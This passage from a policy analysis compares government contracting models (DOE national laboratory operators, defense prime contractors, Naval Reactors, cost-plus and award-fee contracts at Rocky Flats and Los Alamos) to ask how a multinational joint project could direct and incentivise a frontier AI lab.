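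The government usually owns the site and the operator employs the staff, but there are exceptions on both sides. Stanford University owns the land under the SLAC particle physics laboratory and leases it to the Department of Energy. The department approves an operator's most senior appointments and, under a standard clause, can make the operator take someone off the work if the energy secretary approves.

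Congress provides the money each year, and the department's program offices decide which research to pay for. Some offices write their strategy with the laboratories, but the government alone sets the budget. A laboratory can spend a capped share of its funds on research of its own choosing, which is mainly how it enters new fields. It can also work for other agencies and for companies if the department approves. Because it controls the money, the department can start and stop projects, which is one of the two conditions Anderson-Samways and Delaney set for calling a project the government's own.

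The department grades the results every year. The Office of Science, which oversees ten of the laboratories, gives letter grades in eight areas, including research quality, safety and business systems. The grades affect the operator's fee and can lengthen its contract. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists the terms for each laboratory. The University of Chicago's company won a five-year contract to run Argonne in 2006, earned 15 more years, and then received a five-year extension, which will bring its total to 25 years without a second competition.

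Each contractor-run laboratory has a federal site office beside it. The office manages the contract, approves outside work and acts as landlord on federal land. Its contracting officer can stop unsafe work. The officer can also add department directives to the contract without the operator's consent, after giving the operator 30 days to assess the effects. An operator that objects can ask for an exemption or propose an equivalent standard, but laboratory staff describe the process as laborious.

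### The University of California and AT&T

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from its opening in 1952. The two laboratories competed to design nuclear warheads, although the university employed the designers at both. The government could make two laboratories under one contractor compete because it chose the missions and decided which designs to build.

After security lapses and accidents at Los Alamos, the Department of Energy put the contract to run the laboratory out to bid. Companies jointly owned by the University of California and several partners took over Los Alamos in 2006 and Livermore in 2007. A new partnership that also includes the university replaced the first one at Los Alamos in 2018. The university still runs the Berkeley laboratory on its own.

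Sandia began as the part of Los Alamos that turned bomb designs into weapons the military could store and use. The university that ran Los Alamos did not want to do ordnance engineering. In May 1949 President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take over, calling it an opportunity for "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T's manufacturing arm, Western Electric, set up the Sandia Corporation and ran the laboratory from that November until 1993 for its costs, with no profit or fee. As with DuPont, the government was suing the company it asked for help. The Justice Department had gone to court in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T.

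While AT&T ran Sandia, most of the laboratory's presidents came from Western Electric or from Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, and they brought the telephone company's methods of engineering and quality control. When AT&T withdrew, the defense company Martin Marietta took over the Sandia Corporation itself, so the employer's name stayed the same. A Honeywell subsidiary replaced the corporation in 2017.

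Through these changes the laboratories kept their names, sites and missions, and most of their staff. Procurement rules for M&O contracts call for special protection so that people and work can transfer smoothly between operators. A laboratory's status as a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is separate from the operator's contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reviewing FFRDC's* (2000), whenever the department decides whether to extend or compete a contract, it also decides whether to keep sponsoring the center.

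The operators survived too because, like DuPont, they had other work. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to fall back on. If either moved most of its researchers into a government-owned laboratory under an M&O contract, the laboratory and its staff could pass to another operator when the contract ended, as Sandia did. The company would keep its name and whatever commercial business remained outside the laboratory. That would come close to absorption, although nobody had bought or seized the company. The researchers could limit the damage by refusing to move, since rival AI companies would want to hire them.

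### What the government decides and how the contractor does it

The founding principle of these contracts is that the government decides what to do and the contractor decides how to do it. A commission that Congress had ordered to review the laboratories concluded that this principle had eroded at many of them (Glauthier, Cohon and colleagues, 2015). It visited all 17 laboratories and collected data on their supervision, which the Department of Energy (2015) published in a second volume.

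By 2015, 87 of the Department of Energy's 129 standing orders contained requirements for contractors. The department was supposed to review each order every four years, but 60 of the 87 were overdue and some dated back to 1992. Contracts also contained rules from elsewhere in government, including one requiring vending machines to accept and dispense dollar coins. In the first half of 2015 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that oversees the three weapons laboratories, proposed 71 additions or changes to Sandia's contract. Reviewing one of them, on personnel policy, took about 150 hours of staff time, and the department then dropped it.

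The commission also counted the directives in each contract and the federal employees in the site offices:

| Laboratory | Department directives in the contract | Federal staff in the site office |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 97 | 86 |
| Sandia | 85 | 81 |
| Brookhaven | 85 | 27 |
| Livermore | 84 | 83 |
| Argonne | 78 | 25 |
| Oak Ridge | 70 | 40 |
| Ames | 50 | 3 |
| SLAC | 41 | 11.5 |

Brookhaven, a science laboratory, had as many directives as Sandia but a third of the federal staff, so a laboratory's budget explains the size of its federal office better than the number of directives does. When the commission divided each office's staff by its laboratory's budget, 13 of the 14 offices had between 0.03 and 0.07 employees per million dollars. Princeton's plasma laboratory, where nine people oversaw a small budget, had the highest figure. The weapons laboratories' offices were therefore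 less oversized than critics claimed. Still, NASA oversaw its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also a very large center, with 31 people.

The number of external assessments varied even more, from four to more than 300 per laboratory in fiscal 2014, not counting technical reviews of research. Because the laboratories define an assessment differently, the commission did not draw final conclusions from the totals.

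Much of the remaining evidence came from interviews with people who wanted less supervision. At every laboratory, staff complained that spending rules introduced in 2012 discouraged scientists from attending conferences. Of the six laboratories that supplied figures, three sent more people to conferences in 2014 than in 2009 and three sent fewer. Argonne's number rose from 1,969 to 3,541. Changes in research funding could explain some of these differences, but the figures give the complaint little support.

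The commission had better evidence on safety. The department added many safety requirements from the early 2000s, but recorded incidents at the weapons laboratories did not fall significantly. The comparison cannot show how many incidents there would have been without the new rules.

The rules grew out of failures. In 2000 two hard drives went missing at Los Alamos. In 2004 the laboratory mishandled classified data and a laser accident partially blinded a student, which led to a seven-month shutdown that cost $370 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Energy tended to answer a failure at one laboratory with requirements for all of them. Officials can be blamed for approving an activity that goes wrong, but nobody blames them for research that never happened. A client of an AI lab would face the same incentives, probably more strongly.

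Using a contractor still had some advantages despite the supervision. The commission considered the one government-run laboratory less consistent in its research than the best of the others and less able to recruit, and suggested handing its research to a contractor. One laboratory is weak evidence, especially since only about a tenth of its funding paid for its own research. Lockwood, who has experience of both government supercomputing and the AI industry, writes in *A critique of the call for public AI* that absorbing such contractors into the government would constrain them even more.

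### Letting contractors check themselves

The department's main remedy is the contractor assurance system, which it introduced in 2005. The operator monitors its own performance and shares the data. The site office checks that this monitoring works instead of inspecting every activity. Laboratories that perform well should then get more freedom.

Years of conventional inspection at Argonne had failed to fix breaches of the radiation safety rules. The site office, the laboratory and the University of Chicago worked through the problems together, and the laboratory came into compliance. The site office then did fewer inspections alone and more with the laboratory. Some other site offices halved their staff. At the weapons laboratories, however, the department added the new system to the old inspections, which increased the burden.

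Recent GAO work raises the opposite concern, that the government may be trusting systems it cannot judge. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) found that the department evaluates the assurance systems of contractors cleaning up old nuclear sites without having defined what makes such a system effective. At Hanford, Idaho and Los Alamos, ExecutiveGov reported, the cleanup contracts had no clear consequences tied to the systems' results. The department's cleanup office lost a third of its staff between fiscal 2023 and 2025. Laboratory contracts also rely on assurance systems.

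Since fiscal 2020, the same office has tried to specify only what contractors must achieve, using "end state" contracts in which each order names an outcome. GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) counted 57 such orders under nine contracts and concluded that the department needed to use them better to get the results it intended. According to Legis1, the department has also proposed letting lower-level officials approve construction projects of up to $300 million and holding fewer independent reviews, which could affect 66 projects already under way.

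An agency can inspect a contractor too often and still understand too little of its work. A checklist shows whether the contractor followed a procedure, but it takes expertise to know whether the procedure matters. Federal rules require an agency to have the expertise to judge a federally funded research and development center's work before sponsoring the center. A joint project would struggle to meet that condition if the lab it hired understood the technology best.

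The principle was also never meant to cover the most dangerous work. The department's own guidance says its directives should set goals and not methods, except that prescribing methods may be necessary for high-risk functions. The commission limited its main proposal for greater freedom to activities that are unclassified, non-nuclear and not highly hazardous. Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion, has always supervised its contractors' methods closely. A frontier training run for a joint project would almost certainly be classified, and governments would be funding it together largely because they thought it hazardous. An AI lab that signed an M&O contract therefore could not count on choosing its own methods.

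### Defense firms that own their factories

A defense prime contractor has more bargaining power than a laboratory operator, because it usually owns its plants and often keeps the rights to its designs. If the Navy had a dispute with Newport News Shipbuilding, it could not bring in another company to run the shipyard, the way the Energy Department replaced the operator at Sandia. Some contractors, however, work in government-owned plants. The Air Force owns the Fort Worth plant where Lockheed Martin assembles the F-35 fighter, and the Army owns the Ohio factory where General Dynamics builds tanks.

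The firms depend heavily on one buyer. In 2023 the US government provided 73% of Lockheed Martin's sales. Almost all the rest came from foreign customers, many of whom buy through the US government. A company like this is private in law, but the government has four main forms of control over it:

- **Requirements.** The Pentagon specifies what a weapon must do, approves the design at set stages and tests the result.
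- **Audits.** On large contracts without competition, the firm must certify its cost data. Defense Department auditors then check the costs.
- **Security.** A firm cannot do classified work without a clearance. Its top executives need clearances too, and foreign owners may have to give up influence over the business.
- **Exports.** The firm needs a government license to sell weapons abroad, even if it paid for the design itself. Congress has barred exports of the F-22 fighter since 1998, so Lockheed Martin could not sell it to Japan.

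The government does not choose a defense firm's directors or chief executive, and it cannot normally make the firm bid. In 2023 Northrop Grumman announced that it would not bid as prime contractor on the Air Force's next fighter, a contract Boeing later won. A national laboratory's management and operating (M&O) contractor has much less room to refuse, because it exists to do the Department of Energy's work. If it declined an important task, it would have little other work, and it could lose the laboratory when its contract ended.

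The buyer has also shaped the industry. In 1993, as military budgets fell after the Cold War, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told executives at a Pentagon dinner to expect fewer companies to survive. Mergers followed, until the government sued in 1998 to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman. In *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the Defense Department counted how many suppliers were left:

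| Type of supplier | 1990s | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Aerospace and defense prime contractors | 51 | 5 |
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 4 |

The Pentagon gained less power over the surviving defense firms than its position as nearly their only buyer would suggest. Only Newport News can build the Navy's nuclear-powered carriers, and only two yards can build its nuclear submarines. When work runs late, the government can withhold money, but it can't easily switch yards, and it needs the yard to stay solvent. The companies also depend on the government, because they have no other lawful market for the ships.

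Forethought's plan would put a joint project in a similar position from the start, with one contractor and a ban on rival training runs. Until such a ban took effect, a frontier lab would be harder to control than a prime defense contractor such as Lockheed Martin, because losing government orders would hurt it much less.

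## Naval Reactors and government technical direction

Few clients direct their contractors' technical work as closely as Naval Reactors, an Energy Department office that tells contractors how to work as well as what to do. It is responsible for the reactors that power US submarines and aircraft carriers, a total of 97 reactors at the end of 2024. Contractors design the reactors in government-owned laboratories, and shipyards install them. Government engineers approve nearly every detail of design and procedure.

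### One director in two departments

Naval Reactors belongs both to the Navy, which sails the ships, and to the Energy Department, which owns the laboratories. Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who founded it in 1948, held a post on each side and ran the program for 34 years. When he left, President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, with the stated purpose of "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the program. The order puts both halves under one director with a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion (Reagan Library, 1982).

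The president approves the appointment of the director of Naval Reactors, who serves eight years. The navy and energy secretaries can shorten or extend that term only if both agree, so neither can remove the director alone. Counsel Stack's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* gives the statute that keeps the executive order setting these terms in force until Congress changes the law. Without the statute, any later president could have withdrawn the order. Congress first passed the provision in 1984 and re-enacted it in December 2025.

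The office has two design laboratories, Bettis near Pittsburgh and Knolls near Schenectady. Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor, took over from Bechtel in 2018 and runs both, along with two other sites, as the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. In June 2026 the government added $1.03 billion to its contract, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (2026). Fluor and Bechtel were the only bidders in 2018, ExchangeMonitor reported, so the office has very few companies to choose from for its main contractor.

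### How the office directs the work

The best public description of Naval Reactors comes from NASA (2003), which studied the office's safety methods to improve its own. NASA counted about 380 people at headquarters, 300 of them engineers, and 240 more in field offices. But that September the office's deputy director said only about half of the 380 were technical staff. The two laboratories employed about 5,500 people, roughly nine for each government employee. The government staff also oversaw shipyards, suppliers and the fleet.

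A proposed change to a reactor goes through these steps:

1. Laboratory engineers write a recommendation without first asking headquarters whether it would agree. The laboratory therefore stays responsible for its own judgment. The engineers must record any dissent and explain why they rejected it.
2. A headquarters engineer sends the recommendation to specialists for comment and then drafts a reply, which can approve, amend or refuse it.
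3. The draft goes to every section with a stake in the matter. Each reviewer has to be satisfied that the change is sound in their own field and sensible overall. The director gets a pink copy and can put the reply on hold.
4. If the engineers and their section heads can't agree, the dissenters put their objection in writing and the director decides.
5. The laboratory receives the reply, and headquarters expects it to object if it sees a technical mistake.

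Each laboratory has a field office of about 70 people, somewhat smaller than those at the weapons laboratories. These offices differ from ordinary site offices in whom the staff report to and what they can judge. The head of each field office and the contractors' managers talk privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships write regularly. The director therefore hears about a problem from several people, each of whom has a reason to report it promptly. A field representative can stop work, and if one shuts down a training reactor, the operator needs the director's agreement to restart it.

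Contractors inspect themselves first, as they do under the Energy Department's contractor assurance system. The field office then judges the quality of the self-inspection, and a headquarters team judges it again and inspects the work directly. The inspectors are the engineers who wrote the requirements, so they find out which ones don't work in practice. Naval Reactors rarely grants waivers and usually rewrites a requirement for everyone when it proves too narrow.

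Naval Reactors' control extends to people and equipment. Admiral William Houston told senators that the program trains every nuclear operator in the fleet and that its director still interviews hundreds of officer candidates in person (Houston, 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*). The program depends on 30 to 35 critical suppliers, many of which do much of their business with the nuclear navy.

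Naval Reactors is responsible for its reactors through disposal. By 2003 it had dismantled 98 submarines and six cruisers and sent their reactor compartments to Hanford for burial. In 2026 it took back the cleared Idaho site of S1W, the land-based prototype for the first nuclear submarine.

### The safety record and its sources

NASA reported in 2003 that the program had never had a reactor accident in 5,400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By December 2024 the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) counted more than 7,600 reactor-years and 177 million miles. *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, a military news release on DVIDS, gave 7,700 reactor-years in August 2025. A fleet of about 100 reactors would produce the increase since 2003, so the figures are at least consistent.

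The record is excellent, but it can't show that accidents are nearly impossible. Zero accidents in 7,700 reactor-years establishes, with 95% confidence, only that the accident rate is below about one per 2,600 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The record also counts only reactor accidents, not lost ships. Two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, sank with everyone aboard. Navy investigators did not attribute either loss to a reactor accident, although they thought *Thresher*'s reactor had probably shut down when the crew needed power to surface.

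Nearly all these figures come from the office itself. Three of its staff wrote the latest environmental report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), and the director approved it. The office's head of reactor safety signed off on the accuracy of NASA's description. In September 2003 the federal board that oversees safety at defense nuclear sites praised the program in a letter (DNFSB, 2003), but the board relied on the office's annual reports and the joint NASA and Navy studies.

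GAO offers more independent evidence. In 1991 its auditors read more than 1,700 of the 12,000 incident reports from the program's land-based reactors. They found that most reports concerned trivial events, such as blown fuses and loose wires, and that the operators had examined them thoroughly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, also reviews the safety analysis for new naval designs. But Reagan's order lets Naval Reactors write and enforce its own safety standards, so the office is owner, customer and regulator at once. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003) of a hearing on safety oversight describes these roles as sometimes competing.

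### What this much control costs

New designs take a long time. Rickover's office had the first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, at sea in 1955, seven years after the program began. Houston told senators that work on the reactor for the new Columbia class was finishing after more than two decades. The two are not quite comparable, since the Columbia reactor has to run for more than 40 years without refueling. The office can move quickly when a ship has a problem. In 2003 its engineers assessed a circuit problem in about 36 hours, told crews how to work around it, and then developed a permanent fix.

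The system also relies heavily on one person's judgment. S1W originally had so many automatic safety shutoffs that it would not stay running, and Rickover disabled some of them. An official who only knew the rules could not have done that responsibly. But a worse engineer with the same power would be dangerous, and few outsiders could have stopped one. Technical skill also did not guarantee propriety. In 1985 the Navy secretary censured Rickover for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the program.

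### Rickover or the structure?

As far as the public record shows, the program's results did not worsen after Rickover left in 1982, which suggests that they did not depend on him alone. More than half of its accident-free reactor-years came after he left. The program has added about 2,300 reactor-years since mid-2003, and it must have added at least 2,000 between 1982 and 2003, because the fleet was never much smaller than 100 reactors and was usually larger.

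No single company was essential to the laboratories, which have changed contractors over time. Westinghouse, which also sold civilian reactors, and General Electric ran them first. Subsidiaries of Bechtel and Lockheed Martin ran them in 2003, and Fluor runs them now.

The record since 1982 isn't a clean test of the office's structure, because Rickover also chose the generation his successors came from. Every officer who wanted to run a naval reactor had to pass an interview with him, and the first four directors after him, who served until 2012, had all joined the program while he ran it. Reagan's order preserved an organization that already worked and gave it legal protection. The structure probably accounts for the record, but it took a forceful founder and three decades to build, and a new joint project could copy only the legal text.

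### What a joint project would need

Naval Reactors can direct its contractors because its staff can argue with them as equals. Its officials have long said that without comparable expertise at headquarters they could not hold a serious technical discussion with the laboratories. The office hires engineers mostly straight out of college, asks them to stay for five years and sends them to its reactor school for six months. It began doing this when there was no civilian reactor industry to compete for engineers.

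No government publishes a count of officials who could judge a frontier training run. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest government teams in the field, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart was smaller. These teams mostly test models that companies have already trained. To judge a run in progress, a reviewer has to decide from partial results whether a problem lies in the data, the code or the training method, and whether to stop an expensive run to fix it. Few people outside the labs have done this at full scale. A reasonable guess is that a few dozen officials across Forethought's nine founding countries could judge such a run, compared with the 200 to 300 engineers at Naval Reactors' headquarters.

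A project could borrow reviewers from a second lab. Naval Reactors does something similar with Bettis and Knolls, making one laboratory the lead on a design and having the other review it independently. But both laboratories work only for the Navy's program and now share an operator, so neither loses business when the other does well. Two frontier labs would be commercial rivals, so the reviewing lab would learn its competitor's methods and have a motive to find fault. The project would still need enough experts of its own to tell real objections from self-serving ones.

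Several governments would also find it harder to act as one client. Naval Reactors answers to two departments, and the president can settle disputes between them, but the members of a joint project would have no common superior. They could copy Naval Reactors' single director with a long fixed term and let a board, rather than any one government, decide on dismissal. Under Forethought's voting rules, though, Washington could keep the director in office by itself, so the other members might have to accept that director's daily instructions to the lab.

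Technological stability is a less obvious requirement. The office's specifications draw on decades of running similar machines, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. Yet Rickover directed contractors closely in the early 1950s, when nobody had built a submarine reactor. The office tried a sodium-cooled reactor in its second submarine, *Seawolf*, before settling on water cooling for the whole fleet, so some of the stability was its own choice.

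A joint project could make a similar choice only if it had no close rivals, which is another reason Forethought's proposed ban on other large training runs matters. Even then, the five-step review would be too slow for every adjustment during training. Officials could reserve it for decisions that come up a few times per model, such as the size of the run, the security of the site, the safety tests and the release, and leave the daily settings to the lab. The government would then direct the lab less closely than the Navy directs its reactor contractors, but more closely than most national laboratories accept.

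Naval Reactors' authority over the whole life of a reactor would be its hardest power to reproduce for AI models. The Navy can count its reactors and track each one until it is buried. A frontier model shares code, data and methods with the models before and after it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using them after the project has retired its own. To match Naval Reactors, the project would have to control the weights from the first saved version of the model and keep the lab from building them into its own products. Bettis and Knolls never had to accept that restriction because they have no products of their own.

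## Contract types, fees and safety

Naval Reactors can catch a contractor's bad decision because hundreds of government engineers review the work. A client with fewer experts has to rely more on financial incentives, and the type of contract determines how much a cautious decision costs the contractor. US agencies mostly choose among four types.

Under a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on a price before the work starts and the contractor keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Under cost plus fixed fee, the government pays the allowable costs and a fee that stays the same whatever the work costs. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Cost-plus-incentive-fee contracts* (2025) defines cost plus incentive fee, under which a formula lowers the fee when costs exceed a target and raises it when they fall below it. Under cost plus award fee, the contractor gets a base fee, and officials decide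 after each period how much of an extra pool it has earned. GAO's *Contractor Environmental Accountability* describes that pool as a way to motivate exceptional performance.

In the table, *C* is the actual cost of the work and *T* is the target cost. The last column assumes that the contractor spends $400 million on extra safety tests and that the government accepts the expense.

| Contract type | What the contractor earns above its costs | What the tests cost the contractor |
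|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | Price − *C* | $400 million |
| Cost plus incentive fee | Target fee − share × (*C* − *T*), between a minimum and a maximum | $80 million if its share is 20% |
| Cost plus fixed fee | Fixed fee | Nothing |
| Cost plus award fee | Base fee + award pool × fraction that officials grant | Nothing, unless officials mark it down for spending |

### When a fee discourages testing

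Suppose a joint project hires a lab to train a model, with a target cost of $10 billion, a target fee of $500 million and a 20% lab share of any overrun. If the work costs $11 billion, the lab's fee falls by $200 million to $300 million. At $12.5 billion the fee reaches zero. The Federal Acquisition Regulation allows a minimum fee of zero or, in rare cases, a negative one. If the minimum is zero, the government pays every dollar beyond $12.5 billion and the lab no longer has a financial reason to limit costs.

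The lab's safety team now asks for $400 million of extra testing, which would raise the cost and cut the lab's fee by $80 million. The contract also includes a $50 million award for good safety work, which the lab would lose if the project's reviewers noticed that it had skipped the tests. They have a 50% chance of noticing, so skipping the tests costs the lab $25 million on average and saves it $80 million, for an average gain of $55 million.

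The lab gains 20 cents for each dollar it cuts from its costs, but each dollar it spends on tests protects only about 6 cents of its award. Better detection alone would not make the tests profitable for the lab, because it would lose only $50 million even if detection were certain. The project would have to raise the award to $160 million, cut the lab's share of overruns to 6.25%, or pay for the tests separately so that they don't count against the target. A lab has other reasons to test, since its staff may care about safety and an accident could ruin its commercial business, but this contract would give it a financial reason not to.

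Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, an incentive contract with any other incentive must also include a cost incentive or constraint, so an agency can't simply drop the cost incentive and keep the safety award. It can make the cost incentive weak, though. For a first development contract, *Cost-reimbursement incentive contracts*, part of the General Services Administration's procurement manual (GSAM), suggests small fee adjustments for cost and large ones for performance. It suggests waiting until later development and test work to tie the fee mainly to cost.

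### Rewarding what the client can measure

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives. In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and a client pays the worker a fixed amount plus a rate, β, times measured output. When the tasks compete for the same effort, the worker shifts effort toward whichever task pays more at the margin.

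If the client can measure only one task, any positive β draws effort away from the other. If the work is also worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract sets β to zero and pays a flat amount, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The training example is a milder case, because the project can measure testing, though badly.

The result depends on two assumptions that might not hold for a lab. First, the worker has to be willing to do a reasonable amount of work without extra pay for it, which is plausible for researchers who care about the project but less so for a company with more profitable customers waiting. Second, the tasks have to compete with each other. A cost incentive would encourage tests that find faults early enough to save money, but it would discourage tests for dangers that appear only after the model has left the lab, because the contractor doesn't pay for the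 resulting harm.

### Rocky Flats

Rockwell, an aerospace company, ran the Rocky Flats plant near Denver for the Energy Department from 1975 to 1989. The plant made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons. Rockwell worked for a fixed fee at first and for an award fee from 1979.

GAO's *DOE's Award Fees at Rocky Flats Do Not Adequately Reflect Environmental, Safety* (1989) found that the department paid Rockwell $26.8 million in award fees for fiscal 1986 to 1988, about 84% of the money available, despite serious environmental, safety and health problems. The department's evaluators knew about problems but played them down and gave more weight to production, so better detection would not have been enough. A joint project racing to build AGI would be under similar pressure to overlook safety problems at a lab that kept delivering results.

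On 6 June 1989, about 70 agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched the plant for evidence of environmental crimes. An FBI agent had arranged the visit as a briefing on ecoterrorism, according to *Fifty for 150* (Young 2026). Six days earlier, the Energy Department manager who set the award fee had proposed $5.18 million for running the plant during the first half of the fiscal year. He lowered this to $3.63 million after officials at the site reported what they were finding, and headquarters then ordered him to pay $2.72 million. For the second half, another manager proposed $3.74 million, which headquarters cut to $1.58 million.

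Rockwell sued over the cuts, and its successor, Boeing, won. The contract named the official who was to decide the fee. In *The Boeing Company v. The United States* (2007), a U.S. Court of Federal Claims judge ruled that headquarters could advise that official, and could have replaced him, but had broken the contract by dictating the amounts. The government owed Boeing $3.08 million plus interest. The damages raised Rockwell's award fees for the year of the raid from 29% of the maximum to 49%, or $7.56 million.

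The ruling concerned who set the fee, not how well Rockwell had performed. This matters for a joint project because several governments might each want a say in the fee after an accident. The contract would have to specify who decides the fee and by what vote, or a court could restore money the members had agreed to withhold.

Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine. That was $4 million less than it had earned at the plant from 1987 to 1989, according to a congressional report described in The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*.

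After the raid, the department required headquarters to agree to each award fee and gave environment, safety and health at least 51% of the weight in the grading. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1989) also lists a new clause that let officials withhold the fee for poor safety performance.

The first award fee under the new rules went to EG&G, which had replaced Rockwell. A board of department officials rated its work from April to June 1991 as "satisfactory", which would have earned it no award, and listed 29 significant deficiencies. The official who made the final decision added ten points. This raised the award to $1.7 million and the rating to "good", which the department defined as having no significant deficiencies.

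According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1992), the official who raised EG&G's overall score told the auditors that the board had not given the company enough credit for its progress at a site that was in a deplorable state when it took over. This is a reasonable argument, because a contractor that expects no credit for improvement has no reason to take on a bad site. But he did not change the scores for individual areas, so nobody could tell how much weight he had given to safety. The department's safety office opposed the increase but could only advise. The weapons program office, which needed the plant to reopen, had to approve the fee and did.

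### The evidence on defense contracts

The Defense Department uses award fees on a much larger scale. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005) examined whether the department had used award and incentive fees effectively. According to Government Executive (2006), the auditors studied 93 contracts worth $51.6 billion, about a third of the department's spending on such contracts between fiscal 1999 and 2003. GAO estimated from this sample that the department had paid $8 billion in award fees across all the contracts the sample represented, regardless of whether results fell short of, met or exceeded expectations.

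Four programs, including the F-22 and the Joint Strike Fighter, accounted for 46% of the incentive money in the sample. Although these programs were missing their goals, their contractors received most of the fees available. Program offices often graded contractors on things other than cost, schedule and performance, and paid much of the fee for work they rated only acceptable. They also "rolled over" unearned fees, giving the contractor another chance to earn the same money.

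These findings don't prove that fees fail to change behavior, because the auditors could not see how the same contractors would have performed without them. The department had also collected no data to test its belief that fees improved results.

The government later became stricter about award fees. Congress cut almost $65 million from one year's Joint Strike Fighter budget because of rolled-over fees, according to GAO's *Using Award and Incentive Fees Appropriately*. In 2009 new federal rules banned rollover, ruled out award fees for unsatisfactory work and capped the fee for satisfactory work at half the pool. Officials still had to judge what was satisfactory, as they had at Rocky Flats.

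The government has since moved further toward fixed prices. Executive Order 14402 made them the default, and agencies had until 15 July 2026 to update their rules, according to Redstone GCI's *Fixed-Price Contracting Returns as the Default for Federal Contractors*. Other contract types now need a written justification and, above certain amounts, approval from the head of the agency. The rules exclude some research and development, and they don't restrict fixed-price contracts whose award fees depend only on factors other than cost, according to the National Law Review. An agency hiring a frontier lab might therefore find it easiest to offer a fixed price with a safety award on top. That would be a poor choice, because the lab would pay for all $400 million of the extra tests itself.

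### Los Alamos and the ruptured drum

On 14 February 2014, a drum of plutonium waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground repository in New Mexico. Investigators later found that workers at the laboratory had mistakenly used an organic cat litter as an absorbent when packing the drum, which caused a chemical reaction. The accident exposed 21 workers to low doses of radiation and closed the repository. The accident would cost nearly $1 billion, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015).

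The government cut the operator's fee for the year to $6.25 million, about a tenth of the $63.4 million it could have earned, and the operator also lost time on its contract. The lost fee was about 6% of the accident's expected cost. A nuclear waste specialist quoted by the newspaper called the cut an overreaction to one person's mistake, while watchdog groups welcomed it.

The official evaluation for that year illustrates what Holmström and Milgrom described. The laboratory completed all 127 of its main weapons milestones, although it renegotiated one that needed a closed plutonium facility. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated its weapons work "Very Good" and its operations, which included waste handling, "Unsatisfactory". The government could count the milestones, but it only learned how badly the laboratory had packed its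 waste when a drum burst. The operator may have neglected waste for other reasons too, so one year's grades can't show that the fee caused the accident.

The record at Los Alamos gives little support to the idea that larger fees make contractors more careful. The University of California earned about $8 million a year for running the laboratory, while the company that took over in 2006 earned $51.9 million in fiscal 2013, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* (2014). The group, a critic of the laboratory, also reports that the company scored 68% in fiscal 2012. It needed 80% for a contract extension, but an official waived the requirement.

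The university also had safety problems, and NNSA (2005) announced a major cut in the university's fee for fiscal 2004. The nonprofit operator that took over in 2018 lost a significant part of its fee over safety in its first full year, the Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported. Three operators on very different fees had money withheld over safety at the same site, so the site's old facilities and hazardous work probably affected safety more than the fee did.

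### Putting the whole fee at risk

The cut at Los Alamos relied on a type of clause that the Energy Department puts in its M&O contracts, under which a serious failure can cost a contractor money it has earned for other work. In the current version, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), the contracting officer sorts failures into three degrees and reduces the fee for the period without needing the contractor's consent:

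| Degree | Reduction | Examples in safety | Examples in security |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100% | Death or serious injury of a worker | Loss of Top Secret information |
| Second | 11–26% | Injury with minor long-term effects | Loss of Secret information |
| Third | Up to 11% | Failure to notify the department of an event | Loss of Confidential information |

The officer has to consider mitigating factors, including how much control the contractor had, what it did to prevent the event and whether it reported the problem itself. More than one reduction can apply in a year. ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP Contractor NWP Earns Only 7 Percent of FY'14 Available Fee* reports that the company that ran the waste repository lost 25% of its fee under one clause and 50% under another after the radiation release and an earlier truck fire. The company had already missed other targets because the site was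 closed.

In the training example, the clause would put the whole $500 million fee at risk instead of a $50 million award, but that would still be too little to deter many dangerous choices. If the lab runs the tests, it keeps $420 million. If it skips them, it keeps $500 million unless a serious accident follows and officials trace it to the missing tests. Skipping the tests is more profitable on average whenever the chance of losing the fee this way is below 16%. A 5% chance of disaster would alarm any government but cost the lab only $25 million on average.

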